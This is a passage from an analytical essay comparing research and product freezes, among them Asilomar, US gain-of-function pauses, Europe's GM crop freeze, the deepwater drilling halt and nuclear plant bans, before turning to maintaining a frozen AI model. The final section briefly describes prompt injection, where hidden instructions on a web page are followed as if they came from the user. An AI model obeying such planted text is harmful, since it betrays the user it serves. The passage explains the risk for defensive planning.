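Berg and Baltimore replied that the meeting succeeded because its agenda was narrow. Biologists could agree on how far a bacterium might spread because evidence could settle the question, but they had no special authority on eugenics or war. Berg and Baltimore doubted that a similar conference would work for a moral dispute such as the one over stem-cell research. Berg also thought the scientists had won public trust by discussing the hazards openly in front of so many reporters.

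The reply is convincing on ethics, where a meeting of molecular biologists would have had little authority. It is weaker on who set the safety rules. When NIH's committee circulated draft guidelines in 1975, most of the critical letters it received called the draft too lax, according to the National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976). Fredrickson then held a public meeting in February 1976 with advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment. The final guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar statement. This wider process evidently produced workable rules without stopping the research.

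Leaving out weapons was the more serious omission, since deliberate misuse was the only danger that a government was pursuing. But the conference probably could have done little about it. The Soviet Union was planning secret weapons work despite having signed the 1972 treaty, and a recommendation from biologists would not have restrained it. Discussing weapons might also have made the Western scientists less trusting of their Soviet guests.

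Politicians intervened, although many participants had hoped self-regulation would keep them out. Members of Congress drafted bills to control the research, and opponents went to court to stop it. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, imposed its own temporary ban and then set up a review board of mostly non-scientists. These disputes went on for about five years.

### Looser rules and the first insulin

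The scientists had intended to start strict and relax the rules as they learned more. Some of the reassurance was theoretical. In its 1976 environmental statement, NIH calculated that engineered bacteria making up 90 per cent of a population but growing 10 per cent more slowly than their natural rivals would shrink to one in a million in about 200 generations, or little more than a week. Participants at a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that *E. coli* K-12 was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut microbe. Fredrickson dates the first substantial relaxation to the end of 1978, nearly four years after Asilomar. By 2015, according to Grace, the guidelines placed few constraints on research.

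No one has found that the paused experiments would have caused a disaster. According to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, Berg said in 2007 that his group had "overestimated the risks", and in 2015 that its members had privately thought there was little or no danger but could not say it was zero. The precautions were less reliable than they seemed, because the weakened *E. coli* was hardier than its designers believed. The good outcome therefore shows that the hazard was small, but it is little evidence that the containment would have held against a serious one. The clearest lasting benefit was better laboratory practice, since many newcomers to the field had never learned to handle microbes safely.

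The sorting rule steered research on insulin. Copying the insulin gene from human tissue fell into the most restricted class, so in 1978 a Harvard team took its experiment to a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, the British government's former biological warfare centre, where it failed because of contamination with rat DNA. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, worked with chemists at the City of Hope hospital in California, who built the gene from laboratory chemicals. A synthetic gene could not carry a hidden human virus, so it needed much lighter precautions. The team made human insulin in *E. coli* that summer.

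Companies did not have to follow the NIH guidelines, but they generally did, and Grace found that they did so more rigorously than most universities. Companies had more money for safety and more to lose from an accident. Berg believed that Congress lost interest in banning the research because of the prospect of products.

American regulators approved Genentech's insulin, which Eli Lilly manufactured, in October 1982. Until then, diabetics had relied on insulin from pigs and cattle. Engineered microbes now make insulin and many other drugs (Cobb, 2025, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*). Anyone halting the technology now would have to exempt that production or find patients a substitute, a problem Berg's group did not face in 1974.

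## The United States funding pause on gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

In January 2012, influenza researchers adopted a voluntary pause after two laboratories altered a deadly bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The US government's funding pause, which began in October 2014, covered more viruses and lasted longer. Both pauses required someone to predict whether an experiment would make a virus more dangerous, and scientists still argue about some of those predictions.

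### The ferret experiments and the researchers' own pause

By the end of 2011, health authorities had confirmed fewer than 600 human infections with the H5N1 influenza virus, which had killed more than half of those people. The virus spread very poorly between people. Two research groups wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread easily, and they used ferrets because ferrets catch and transmit influenza much as people do.

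In Rotterdam, Ron Fouchier's group introduced a few mutations into H5N1 and then passed the virus from one ferret to the next. After ten rounds it could infect ferrets in neighbouring cages, and as few as five mutations seemed to be enough. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin put a mutated H5N1 surface gene into the 2009 pandemic flu virus, which already spread easily. None of the ferrets that caught either virus through the air died.

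NIH had paid for both projects. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details needed to repeat the work. That month three senior NIH officials defended the experiments in the Washington Post. In *The Fauci factor*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, Wain-Hobson (2026) argues that their article made it impossible for virologists to speak freely, because the people who controlled their funding had taken sides.

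On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and on work with the live H5N1 viruses that already spread between ferrets. They would continue testing how well natural H5N1 viruses could spread. Most H5N1 research never stopped, although Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* calls this a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research.

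The researchers' pause lasted a year. In March 2012 the advisory board dropped its objection to publishing revised versions of the papers, and both appeared by June. When the researchers ended their pause on 23 January 2013, they said that work should not restart in countries that had not yet settled their conditions for it. They said this applied to the United States and to American-funded projects elsewhere. In February 2013, HHS introduced a special review for H5N1 proposals.

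### What the government stopped in 2014

Three laboratory accidents came to light in the summer of 2014. Dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have breathed in live anthrax because colleagues had failed to kill a sample properly. The CDC had also sent another laboratory a mild bird flu virus contaminated with H5N1. In July, a scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storage room on the NIH campus. None of these accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment, but NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* cited them as the reason for reassessing the risks of that research.

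The terms HHS published covered "enhanced pathogenicity and/or transmissibility in mammals via the respiratory route" (pathogenicity is the ability to cause disease). They excluded changes that made a virus deadlier only to chickens, as well as work on Ebola, which was then killing thousands in West Africa. Officials chose influenza, MERS and SARS viruses because they can cause serious illness and spread through the air, and so might start a pandemic. The influenza category included seasonal strains as well as bird flu.

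The pause applied to experiments that scientists expected beforehand to make a virus more dangerous, so it did not stop vaccine production or surveillance. Manufacturers usually combine surface-protein genes from a circulating flu strain with genes from a laboratory strain that grows well in eggs and poorly in people, and the result is normally weaker than the natural virus.

Scientists could also still learn a good deal by studying parts of viruses. In 2017 a team at the Scripps Research Institute in California reported three mutations that would let the surface protein of H7N9, a bird flu then infecting people in China, attach to human cells. The team tested the isolated protein and made no infectious virus. The pause barred federal funding for the experiment that could have shown whether a whole virus with those mutations would spread between ferrets, so that remained unknown.

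According to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*, the announcement surprised many researchers and left them unsure how to proceed. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had argued for tighter control, called it "really excellent news".

### Which projects the pause caught

NIH's initial list of 18 projects grew to 21, the number Discover gives. Stopping was voluntary under existing grants, so Discover overstates the pause when it says the government shut off the projects' funding. NIH later let about ten of the projects go ahead.

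A project could get out of the pause in two ways. NIH and the scientist could review the experiments in detail and conclude that the work did not meet the definition, or the scientist could request an exception. An exception required the head of the funding agency to determine in writing that the research was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". HHS told researchers to start with their programme officer, who would pass plausible cases upwards.

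Research on MERS shows why the second route was needed. The MERS virus does not infect ordinary mice, because the protein it attaches to on human cells has a slightly different shape in mice. Scientists wanted to breed a strain that would make mice ill so they could test vaccines and drugs. That strain would be more harmful in a mammal, so the work fell within the definition, even though a virus adapted to mice often becomes weaker in people. MERS was killing people in Saudi Arabia at the time, and there was no vaccine. NIH exempted some MERS projects in December 2014.

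Another case, from Ralph Baric's laboratory at the University of North Carolina, was harder to classify. Baric's team had taken a SARS virus already adapted to mice and replaced its spike gene, which makes the protein that attaches to cells, with the spike gene of a bat coronavirus called SHC014. The work began before the pause, and NIH let it continue after a review. In results published in 2015, the hybrid made mice less sick than the mouse-adapted SARS virus did, but sicker than a similar hybrid with the spike of the original human SARS virus.

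Whether Baric's team had enhanced a virus depended on the virus chosen for comparison, which the terms of the pause did not specify. This omission mattered little for the ferret experiments, in which a virus gained the ability to spread through the air, but it left officials a lot of discretion over hybrids.

### A one-year process that took three

In October 2014, officials set out a timetable for the review, with the advisory board leading and the National Academies holding public meetings.

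| Step | Planned date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory board's recommendations | April 2015 | May 2016 |
| New policy | July 2015 | White House guidance in January 2017, HHS framework in December 2017 |
| End of the pause | Before mid-October 2015 | 19 December 2017 |

The board first needed a study of the risks and benefits, which caused part of the delay. NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy in Maryland, to do it. In a report of more than 1,000 pages, the firm mostly estimated how much a given change to a virus would increase the harm from an accident, compared with the natural strain. It could not reliably estimate how often accidents would happen, because laboratories had collected too little data on human error. It found that most of the changes added little risk, but a few could add a great deal.

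Wain-Hobson complains that Gryphon never weighed the risks against the supposed benefits. He is right that the report did not compare the two directly, though it did assess benefits in a separate, less quantitative part. The comparison was left to the advisory board, which concluded in May 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. The board recommended special review for experiments likely to produce a pathogen that was both highly virulent and able to spread widely and uncontrollably among people, and it wanted the government to find ways to oversee such work regardless of who funded it.

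HHS adopted most of the first recommendation in its December 2017 framework, and NIH lifted the pause on new and continuing funding the same day. The framework covered any pathogen that could cause a pandemic, whereas the pause had covered three kinds of virus. But it set a higher threshold, so a virus that was only somewhat more harmful in mammals no longer qualified. It expressly excluded surveillance and making vaccine strains. For proposals above the threshold, a panel from across the department would check, among other things, that the benefits justified the risks and that researchers could not answer the same question with a safer method.

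*Discover* reported that some influenza and MERS studies stayed on hold after the pause ended. The panel then approved work by Kawaoka's and Fouchier's groups, whose experiments had started the argument. HHS did not announce the approvals, and the public learned of them from a report in *Science* in February 2019. Critics objected that the panel's members and reasoning were secret. HHS reviewed only three projects in the framework's first five years. For the third, NIH decided to fund alternative experiments that didn't involve an enhanced pathogen.

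Critics thought the framework caught too little because the panel could review only the projects that funding officers referred, and the officers rarely referred any. Many virologists thought the three referrals showed that truly dangerous experiments were rare. Outsiders cannot tell who was right without knowing which projects the officers considered but did not refer.

### Money outside the government's control

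The pause worked only through federal funding, so researchers without that funding could still do such work. In 2013, scientists at a government institute in Harbin, China, had already reported making 127 hybrids of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic virus, some of which spread through the air between guinea pigs.

After 2017, scientists could still call a modified virus stronger or weaker depending on which virus they compared it with. In October 2022, scientists at Boston University reported that they had put the spike protein of the Omicron variant into the original strain of the Covid-19 virus. The hybrid killed 80 per cent of the mice they infected, whereas Omicron killed none and the original strain killed all of them. The university said the hybrid was less dangerous than the original. It also said it had paid for the experiments itself and did not need NIH's permission, but NIH officials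 said they should have been told.

Withholding funding was fairly effective inside the United States, because NIH paid for much of the country's virology and a university that displeased it risked losing its other grants. It was weakest abroad, where a government could fund its own scientists. If a project had both American and foreign funding, the United States could withhold its share but could not necessarily stop the experiment.

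### The dispute over Wuhan

In 2014 NIH awarded a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a research charity in New York, which passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Scientists there were collecting coronaviruses from bats to learn which could infect people. They put spike genes from other bat viruses into WIV1, a bat relative of the SARS virus that they could grow in the laboratory. They tested the hybrids on human cells and on mice engineered to carry the human version of the protein that the virus attaches to.

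Drawing on NIH emails, the campaign group U.S. Right to Know reports in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* that NIH managers flagged the work in 2016 for an internal committee, which cleared it. The charity EcoHealth had proposed making hybrids based on the WIV1 and MERS viruses. In July 2016, NIH told EcoHealth that the experiments were outside the pause. Officials did not expect a more dangerous virus, because nobody had shown that WIV1 infected people and earlier hybrids of this kind had been weaker in mice. They required the scientists to stop and report at once if any hybrid grew more than ten times better than its parent.

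Critics of the decision point out that the Wuhan team wanted to see whether new spikes would let a virus infect human cells, which many biologists would call gain of function. Some engineered mice infected with one hybrid virus later became sicker than those infected with WIV1. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that this result was unexpected and that EcoHealth had failed to report it promptly. EcoHealth denied the reporting failure. In January 2025 HHS barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

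NIH's defenders answer that the pause defined gain-of-function research more narrowly than everyday usage does. Anthony Fauci, who headed NIH's infectious disease institute, told the Senate in 2021 that NIH had not funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Lawrence Tabak, then the agency's second-ranking official, gave a House committee a more careful answer in 2024, saying that NIH had funded such research in the generic sense of the term but not in the regulatory sense.

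Tabak's answer fits the documents best. The pause depended on what people reasonably expected beforehand, so a surprising result in mice could not show that NIH had broken the rule. But the limit on growth shows that officials thought an increase was possible, and they were judging a project that their own agency funded. A reasonable reviewer could have decided the other way. The dispute is separate from how Covid-19 began, because the hybrids described in the grant reports are too genetically different from the pandemic virus to have become it.

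### From the 2024 policy to the second halt

The pandemic and the Wuhan dispute increased pressure for stricter rules. In May 2024 the White House published a policy that merged oversight of pandemic pathogens with older rules on research that others could misuse. It divided regulated work into two categories. *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) reports that the policy banned federal funding for both categories in seven countries, including China and Russia. NIH planned to apply the policy from 6 May 2025.

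The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that halted federal support for "dangerous gain-of-function research." The order also called for a new policy within 120 days, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*. In June, NIH announced that it would end its support for such work in countries of concern or countries without adequate oversight, and suspend its support for the rest. The halt was much broader than the 2014 pause because it covered any infectious agent or toxin that research might make more harmful or transmissible.

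NIH officials disagreed over how to apply the 2025 pause. Staff at the infectious disease institute listed projects that might qualify, then removed those they judged harmless. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list, according to an NIH statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. In 2014, officials had worked through each case with the scientists. Memoli's approach made it harder for staff to exempt a favoured project, but it also halted more work that posed little danger. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026).

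The replacement policy, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), was dated 20 July, more than ten months late. It formally replaced the 2024 policy and the oversight rules of 2012, 2014 and 2017.

| Rule | Pathogens covered | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Influenza, MERS and SARS viruses | Expected to become more harmful or transmissible in mammals through the air | No new federal money until a policy was ready |
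| 2017 framework | Any potential pandemic pathogen | Enhanced, and likely to be both highly virulent and able to spread uncontrollably among people | Review by an HHS panel before funding |
| 2024 policy | Listed agents and potential pandemic pathogens | Two categories, according to the agent and the expected result | Review before the work, and no money for it in seven countries |
| 2026 policy | Any biological agent | A substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, with serious harm to society | No federal money |

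The seven outcomes include greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment, and the recreation of an extinct pathogen such as the 1918 influenza virus. Researchers whose work could have one of these results must submit it to a new independent review body, which has 90 days to make a recommendation. An experiment that unexpectedly meets the definition must stop, and the scientist must report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy does not restrict the development of essential medical products. Purely computational research, including the design of new organisms by software, also remains legal unless it involves a foreign institution or person of concern.

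NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents the policy as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. That is accurate for federally funded research, but the prohibition largely does not cover privately funded work. Universities that receive federal grants must report such privately funded work every year, while institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight. The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research by American organisations would require a new law.

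Supporters such as Wain-Hobson welcome the ban on experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, and the extra review for uncertain cases. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, who would rather pay for safer laboratories than prohibit work that might help detect or treat disease. Lipsitch, who had praised the 2014 pause, told Huxiu's source that the new rules might be too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall said the rules were meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

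Lipsitch's doubt is the best justified, because reviewers will still have to predict what an experiment will produce, and now also whether the result could seriously harm society. The suspended tuberculosis projects show how broadly officials can apply a vague definition, though Memoli's order put the projects on hold before any independent reviewer had looked at them.

The second halt is meant to end in a similar way to the first. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that the suspension will be lifted once agencies have issued their guidance and the review body exists. One passage of the government's policy gives agencies 120 days to issue the guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is in either November 2026 or January 2027. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for its researchers, still described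 the NIH guidance as pending and the flagged projects as paused.

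## Freezes on new products while old ones stayed on sale

Warheads, plasmids and enhanced viruses had few paying customers, so the people who halted work on them could largely ignore the market. Other freezes affected products that people were already buying. From October 1998 to May 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops, but companies kept selling those already approved. In 2010 the US government stopped new deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico but let existing wells keep pumping. California has barred new nuclear plants since 1976, and utilities in the rest of the United States stopped ordering them for about three decades, while existing reactors kept supplying electricity.

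### Europe's halt on new GM crops

In the 1990s, a company that wanted to sell a GM crop in the EU applied to one national government, which assessed the crop's safety. If other governments objected, the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafted a decision and put it to a weighted vote of the member states. If neither the states' representatives nor their ministers reached the required majority, the Commission could approve the crop itself after three months.

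In June 1999 Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would act to suspend new authorisations until the EU adopted rules for labelling and tracing GM products. No law or formal decision followed, but applications stalled anyway, as Wüger (2006) describes in *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*. Governments kept asking for more information, and when a new directive replaced the old one in October 2002, companies had to update their applications and be assessed again. France never gave its final consent to two rapeseed products that the Commission had approved before the freeze. The five governments could not have kept this up alone, because the Commission could approve crops when ministers were deadlocked, but it evidently preferred not to overrule them.

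Companies could still sell everything approved earlier. A Commission briefing reprinted in SeedQuest's *Question and Answers on the regulation of GMOs in the EU* (2004) lists 18 authorisations. Eleven were for field crops, mostly maize and rapeseed, and the rest were for carnations, animal vaccines and a test kit for milk. Food makers could also sell processed products such as oil and flour just by notifying the Commission that they were "substantially equivalent" to conventional ones. Oil from two types of GM cotton reached the market this way in December 2002, during the freeze.

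A freeze could hold up a new product from a crop while older products from the same crop stayed on sale. Europe had allowed imports of grain from Bt11, a maize that makes its own insecticide, since 1998, and manufacturers used the grain in animal feed, snacks and soft drinks. In February 1999 Bt11's developer applied to sell sweet corn from the same maize line, canned or fresh, and waited more than five years for an answer.

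Some governments also banned crops that the EU had already approved. EU law let them do so provisionally if they had new evidence of a risk. Austria did this three times, France twice, and Germany, Greece, Luxembourg and Britain once each. The EU's scientific committees found no new evidence to justify any of the bans, but the governments kept them and the Commission did not take the governments to court. The approved crops were therefore on sale in the EU, but not all of them in every country.

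### What happened to Europe's approved crops

Spain was the main European grower of GM crops. Its farmers planted Bt176, a Syngenta maize that resists a caterpillar called the corn borer. According to figures in the trade magazine Seed World, they grew 22,000 hectares of insect-resistant maize in 1998, 12,000 in 2001 and 32,000 in 2003. The area rose to 58,000 hectares in 2004.

Much of that jump came from MON810, a similar maize from Monsanto that the EU had already authorised in 1998. Spanish farmers could not buy seed until breeders registered varieties containing it in 2003, according to European Seed. Spain soon banned planting of Bt176, which had covered almost two-thirds of its GM land, according to GMWatch's *EU's biggest biotech crop banned*, and MON810 replaced it. Seed companies have since bred the same modification into more than 200 varieties, according to Almudena de la Cruz,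 and Spanish planting peaked at 137,000 hectares in 2013. The companies could keep improving the rest of the plant because the EU's safety approval applied to the inserted gene.

The approved crops also needed some upkeep. Corn borers can evolve resistance to the insecticide in the maize. To slow this, farmers plant strips of conventional maize, where susceptible insects survive and breed with any resistant ones. Seed companies remind farmers to plant these strips.

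American exporters lost the most. US farmers were planting newer varieties that Europe had not approved, and grain from many farms mixes in storage, so traders could not safely ship even the maize that Europe accepted. CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's de facto GM moratorium* reports that US industry groups, which had an interest in the dispute, put the loss at about $300 million a year. The freeze gave many European consumers who distrusted GM food what they wanted, while the EU's livestock farmers could still buy GM soya and several kinds of maize.

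### How the approvals freeze ended

The new labelling and tracing rules took full effect on 18 April 2004. Eight days later, ministers split over approving Bt11 sweet corn, with six countries in favour, six against and three abstaining. The Commission then approved the product itself on 19 May, according to Times Higher Education's *Commission authorises import of canned GM-sweet corn under new strict labelling conditions* (2004). Syngenta decided not to sell it for human consumption. A senior manager, André Goig, said consumer opposition had made food companies reluctant to use GM ingredients, according to vLex's *Syngenta renuncia a comercializar su maíz transgénico*.

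The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. The EU denied that there had been a moratorium on approving biotech products. In September 2006 a WTO panel ruled that there had been one from June 1999 to August 2003 and that it had caused "undue delays", according to the US Trade Representative's case history, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. The panel found similar delays for 24 of the 27 products the three countries had named. It also ruled against the national bans because the governments had not based them on proper risk assessments.

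The EU lost the case because it had imposed its halt by stalling an approval process that it was obliged to complete. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe or whether a country could openly ban them. Approvals had resumed before the ruling, so it changed little. The United States asked for permission to retaliate in January 2008, then agreed a month later to suspend the arbitration. Several governments said they would defend their bans, and in 2015 the EU gave its member countries the right to forbid GM cultivation on grounds other than safety.

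The freeze has hardly ended for growing GM crops, as opposed to importing them. The Belgian Biosafety Server's *EU regulatory framework on biosafety* lists only two GM crops authorised for cultivation, MON810 and a potato approved in 2010. A court annulled the potato's approval in 2013.

### The 2010 halt on deepwater drilling

On 20 April 2010 a blowout at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig, killed 11 workers and started the largest marine oil spill in American history. President Obama ordered a six-month suspension of deepwater drilling on 27 May. The order stopped work on 33 exploratory wells and froze permits for new ones in water more than 500 feet deep. Wells already producing oil could keep operating.

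Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply ships for the rigs, sued. On 22 June a federal judge in New Orleans, Martin Feldman, blocked the order, finding that the Interior Department had not justified treating every deepwater rig as an immediate danger because one had failed. On 12 July the department issued a second suspension, which gave fuller reasons and defined the banned rigs by their equipment instead of water depth. It lifted that suspension on 12 October, about seven weeks early. Companies still had to meet new safety rules, and the first permit for a type of well covered by the suspension came only at the end of February 2011, so the halt lasted about nine months in practice.

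An oil well produces less each year because the pressure in the reservoir falls as the oil comes out, so companies drill continually to make up for the decline. In *Gulf of Mexico crude oil production will increase with new projects* (2021), the US Energy Information Administration expected 13 new projects to supply about 12 per cent of the Gulf's oil by the end of 2022. A halt on drilling therefore reduces production only slightly at first, but by more over time.

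In July 2010 the EIA expected the deepwater moratorium to reduce output by 10,000 barrels a day in September 2010 and by nearly 100,000 in December 2011, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *EIA hikes production loss estimate from deepwater ban*. It put the average loss for 2011 at 82,000 barrels a day. Petroleum News reported that the agency forecast a total decline in Gulf output of 120,000 barrels a day that year, from all causes. Output fell by much more, according to official production data.

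| Year | Oil from federal waters in the Gulf (million barrels a day) |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 1.56 |
| 2010 | 1.55 |
| 2011 | 1.32 |
| 2012 | 1.27 |
| 2013 | 1.25 |
| 2014 | 1.40 |
| 2016 | 1.60 |

Output fell by about 230,000 barrels a day in 2011, nearly twice the forecast decline, and did not pass its 2009 level until 2016. The slow return of permits probably explains part of the difference from the forecast, since the forecasters had assumed a six-month halt. Companies had also begun few new projects after oil prices collapsed in 2008, which would have reduced output even without the moratorium. The timing fits a shortage of new wells, but the output totals are not enough to determine how much of that shortage the moratorium caused.

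The losses fell on rig owners, their crews and the companies that supplied them. A government report of September 2010, *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium*, criticised earlier studies for assuming that employers would dismiss every idle worker. Companies with producing wells kept their income but did not get a higher price for their oil. The report expected no discernible effect on prices, because the expected loss of production in 2011 was about a tenth of one per cent of the world total and other countries had plenty of spare capacity.

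### California's ban on new nuclear plants

In 1976 California forbade new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to permanently dispose of highly radioactive waste. The federal government has still not opened a permanent disposal site. That year, voters rejected a stricter proposal that would also have imposed new safety conditions on reactors already running, after the industry spent millions of dollars opposing it.

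Legislators also exempted reactors under construction. Casemine's *Cal. Public Resources Code § 25524.2* names four "existing" reactors, two at Diablo Canyon and two at San Onofre. Utilities were still building all four in 1976, and none supplied power until the 1980s. Because the owners had already spent heavily on these reactors, the exemption made the law easier for them to accept.

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the owner of Diablo Canyon, fought California's ban on new nuclear plants up to the Supreme Court. It had hoped to build ten plants along the coast, according to the Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026). PG&E argued that only the federal government could regulate nuclear power. California argued that reactors with nowhere to send their waste might become very expensive or have to close. In 1983 the court upheld the ban, ruling that the federal government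 regulates nuclear safety but states can regulate the economics of their electricity supply.

The ban stopped at least one plant, Sundesert, which San Diego Gas & Electric gave up in 1978 after legislators refused to exempt it. But utilities in states without such a law were also abandoning reactors, so PG&E would probably not have built most of its ten planned reactors even without the ban.

Only two of California's reactors still run, both at Diablo Canyon. The owners of San Onofre closed its last two in 2013, after newly fitted steam generators wore out within about two years. The new generators differed in design from the originals and vibrated in ways their makers had not predicted. PG&E planned to close Diablo Canyon by 2025, but legislators feared power shortages and in 2022 voted to let it run until 2030. The freeze on new plants remains in force. An Assembly committee blocked the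 latest attempt to change the law in April 2026, although Daily Journal's *Is California ready to revisit nuclear?* (2026) reports that rising energy demand, climate goals and an oil shock have led policymakers to reconsider the freeze.

### More power from the reactors already built

No federal law stopped utilities from building reactors, though regulators briefly paused licensing after the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Utilities had already stopped ordering reactors by then, because construction costs and interest rates had risen and demand for electricity was growing much more slowly than expected. They eventually cancelled every reactor ordered between 1974 and 1978, and then placed no orders for about three decades. Reactors already under construction kept entering service, and the number in operation reached 112 in 1990.

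The fleet then shrank, but it produced more electricity.

| | 1990 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors | 112 | 96 |
| Total capacity (gigawatts) | 99.6 | 98.1 |
| Capacity factor | 66% | 93% |
| Electricity (billion kilowatt-hours) | 577 | 809 |

The capacity factor is the share of its maximum possible output that a plant actually produces in a year. With 8,760 hours in a year, the electricity produced is

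capacity × 8,760 × capacity factor

The reactors operating in 2019 would have produced about 567 billion kilowatt-hours at the 1990 capacity factor, slightly less than the fleet produced in 1990. Higher utilisation therefore explains the whole increase in output. Operators cut the average refuelling shutdown from more than three months in 1990 to just over one month. They also ran reactors longer between refuellings and had fewer unplanned shutdowns.

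Uprates kept the fleet's capacity almost level while reactors closed. An uprate is permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a reactor at higher power than its original licence allowed. The smallest uprates, of up to about 2 per cent, come from measuring water flow more precisely. Safety analyses had allowed for a 2 per cent error in calculating a reactor's power, and better instruments let operators use most of that allowance. The largest, of up to 20 per cent, require new turbines, pumps or generators. The NRC has approved uprates totalling about 8,000 megawatts, roughly the output of eight large reactors. Engineers similarly improved the W76 warhead's fuze while leaving its nuclear explosive unchanged.

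Utilities started building again in the 2010s. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia entered service in 2023 and 2024, years late and at more than twice their expected cost.

### Who profits from a freeze

A freeze can benefit the owners of existing products by keeping out newer rivals, and they may also be able to raise prices if demand grows while supply is fixed. These benefits can influence politics. Zilberman, Graff and colleagues, in *The Political Economy of Biotechnology*, argue that the rules on GM crops reflect different groups' conflicting interests and power. The economist Justus Wesseler points out that insect-resistant crops reduce pesticide sales while making money for the companies that own the seeds, so pesticide makers had reason to welcome Europe's halt. That does not show that they caused it, and the five governments that declared it in 1999 cited health and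 the environment.

The owners of the frozen products gained little in these cases. Until 2003 Syngenta's Bt176 was the only insect-resistant GM maize that Spanish farmers could plant, but they could spray conventional maize instead, and the freeze held up Syngenta's own new products along with its rivals'. Gulf producers sold into a world market where the missing oil made little difference. PG&E opposed California's law because a regulated utility earns its return on what it builds. Nationally, reactor owners benefited for a time from having largely paid off their plants' construction costs, but they had to compete with gas-fired power stations. Thirteen reactors closed between 2013 and 2022, several of them because cheap gas had made them unprofitable.

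An owner is therefore likely to profit from a freeze only if customers have no good substitute and the owner had little to gain from selling the next version. AI developers would own both the models left in service and the ones delayed, so their interests could be as mixed as Syngenta's.

### Running down or working harder

Oil fields, approved crops and reactors fared differently because use affected them differently. Pumping depletes an oil field, so a freeze on drilling soon reduces output, and operators have little spare production to replace it. A seed company can multiply an approved crop every year, and the area planted in Spain depended on demand and on breeders using an approval they already had. Reactors had a third of their capacity unused in 1990.

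Running existing plants better can hide the effect of a freeze for a while. In the 1990s and early 2000s, American reactors produced more electricity although their number had fallen. Since the mid-2000s they have produced roughly 800 billion kilowatt-hours a year, because a fleet already running at about 90 per cent of its capacity has little room to do more. Once a fleet reaches that point, any large increase has to come from new plants.

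## What it takes to keep a frozen AI model in service

A trained AI model's parameters are numbers in a file, so they do not decay as a warhead does. A company that copies the file in ten years will get the same numbers, and engineers can load it onto new chips when the old ones fail. A frozen model gets worse only relative to its surroundings, as an unchanged influenza vaccine does. The model's knowledge goes out of date, attackers learn how to exploit it, and the software around it changes.

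### Upkeep with the parameters fixed

| What goes wrong | Remedies that need no training | Remedies that need training |
|---|---|---|
| The model's information goes out of date | Search, or documents added to the user's request | Fine-tuning on recent text |
| People find new ways to misuse the model | Account suspensions, extra instructions, keyword filters | New classifiers, or fine-tuning the model to refuse |
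| Other software changes | Adapters, or new manuals added to the request | Fine-tuning on the new version |
| The model does damage during long tasks | Narrower permissions, human approval of risky steps | Reinforcement learning that penalises the behaviour |

Fine-tuning means adjusting a finished model's parameters with a comparatively small set of new examples. It is a form of post-training.

A model frozen in late 2026 would contain nothing about the elections, drug approvals and court rulings of the next three years. Search can supply this information. A program looks up current documents and adds their text to the user's question, and the model answers from both. This works well for single facts, for which developers generally find it more reliable than fine-tuning. It works less well when a whole field has changed, because the relevant documents may be longer than the model can take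 in at once, and models often answer from old information without searching.

Search also creates new maintenance work. A web page can contain hidden instructions, and a model that reads the page may follow them as if they came from the user. Search can also make a frozen model more dangerous even though its parameters stay the same, because the model can read about a newly disclosed software flaw and write code to exploit it.

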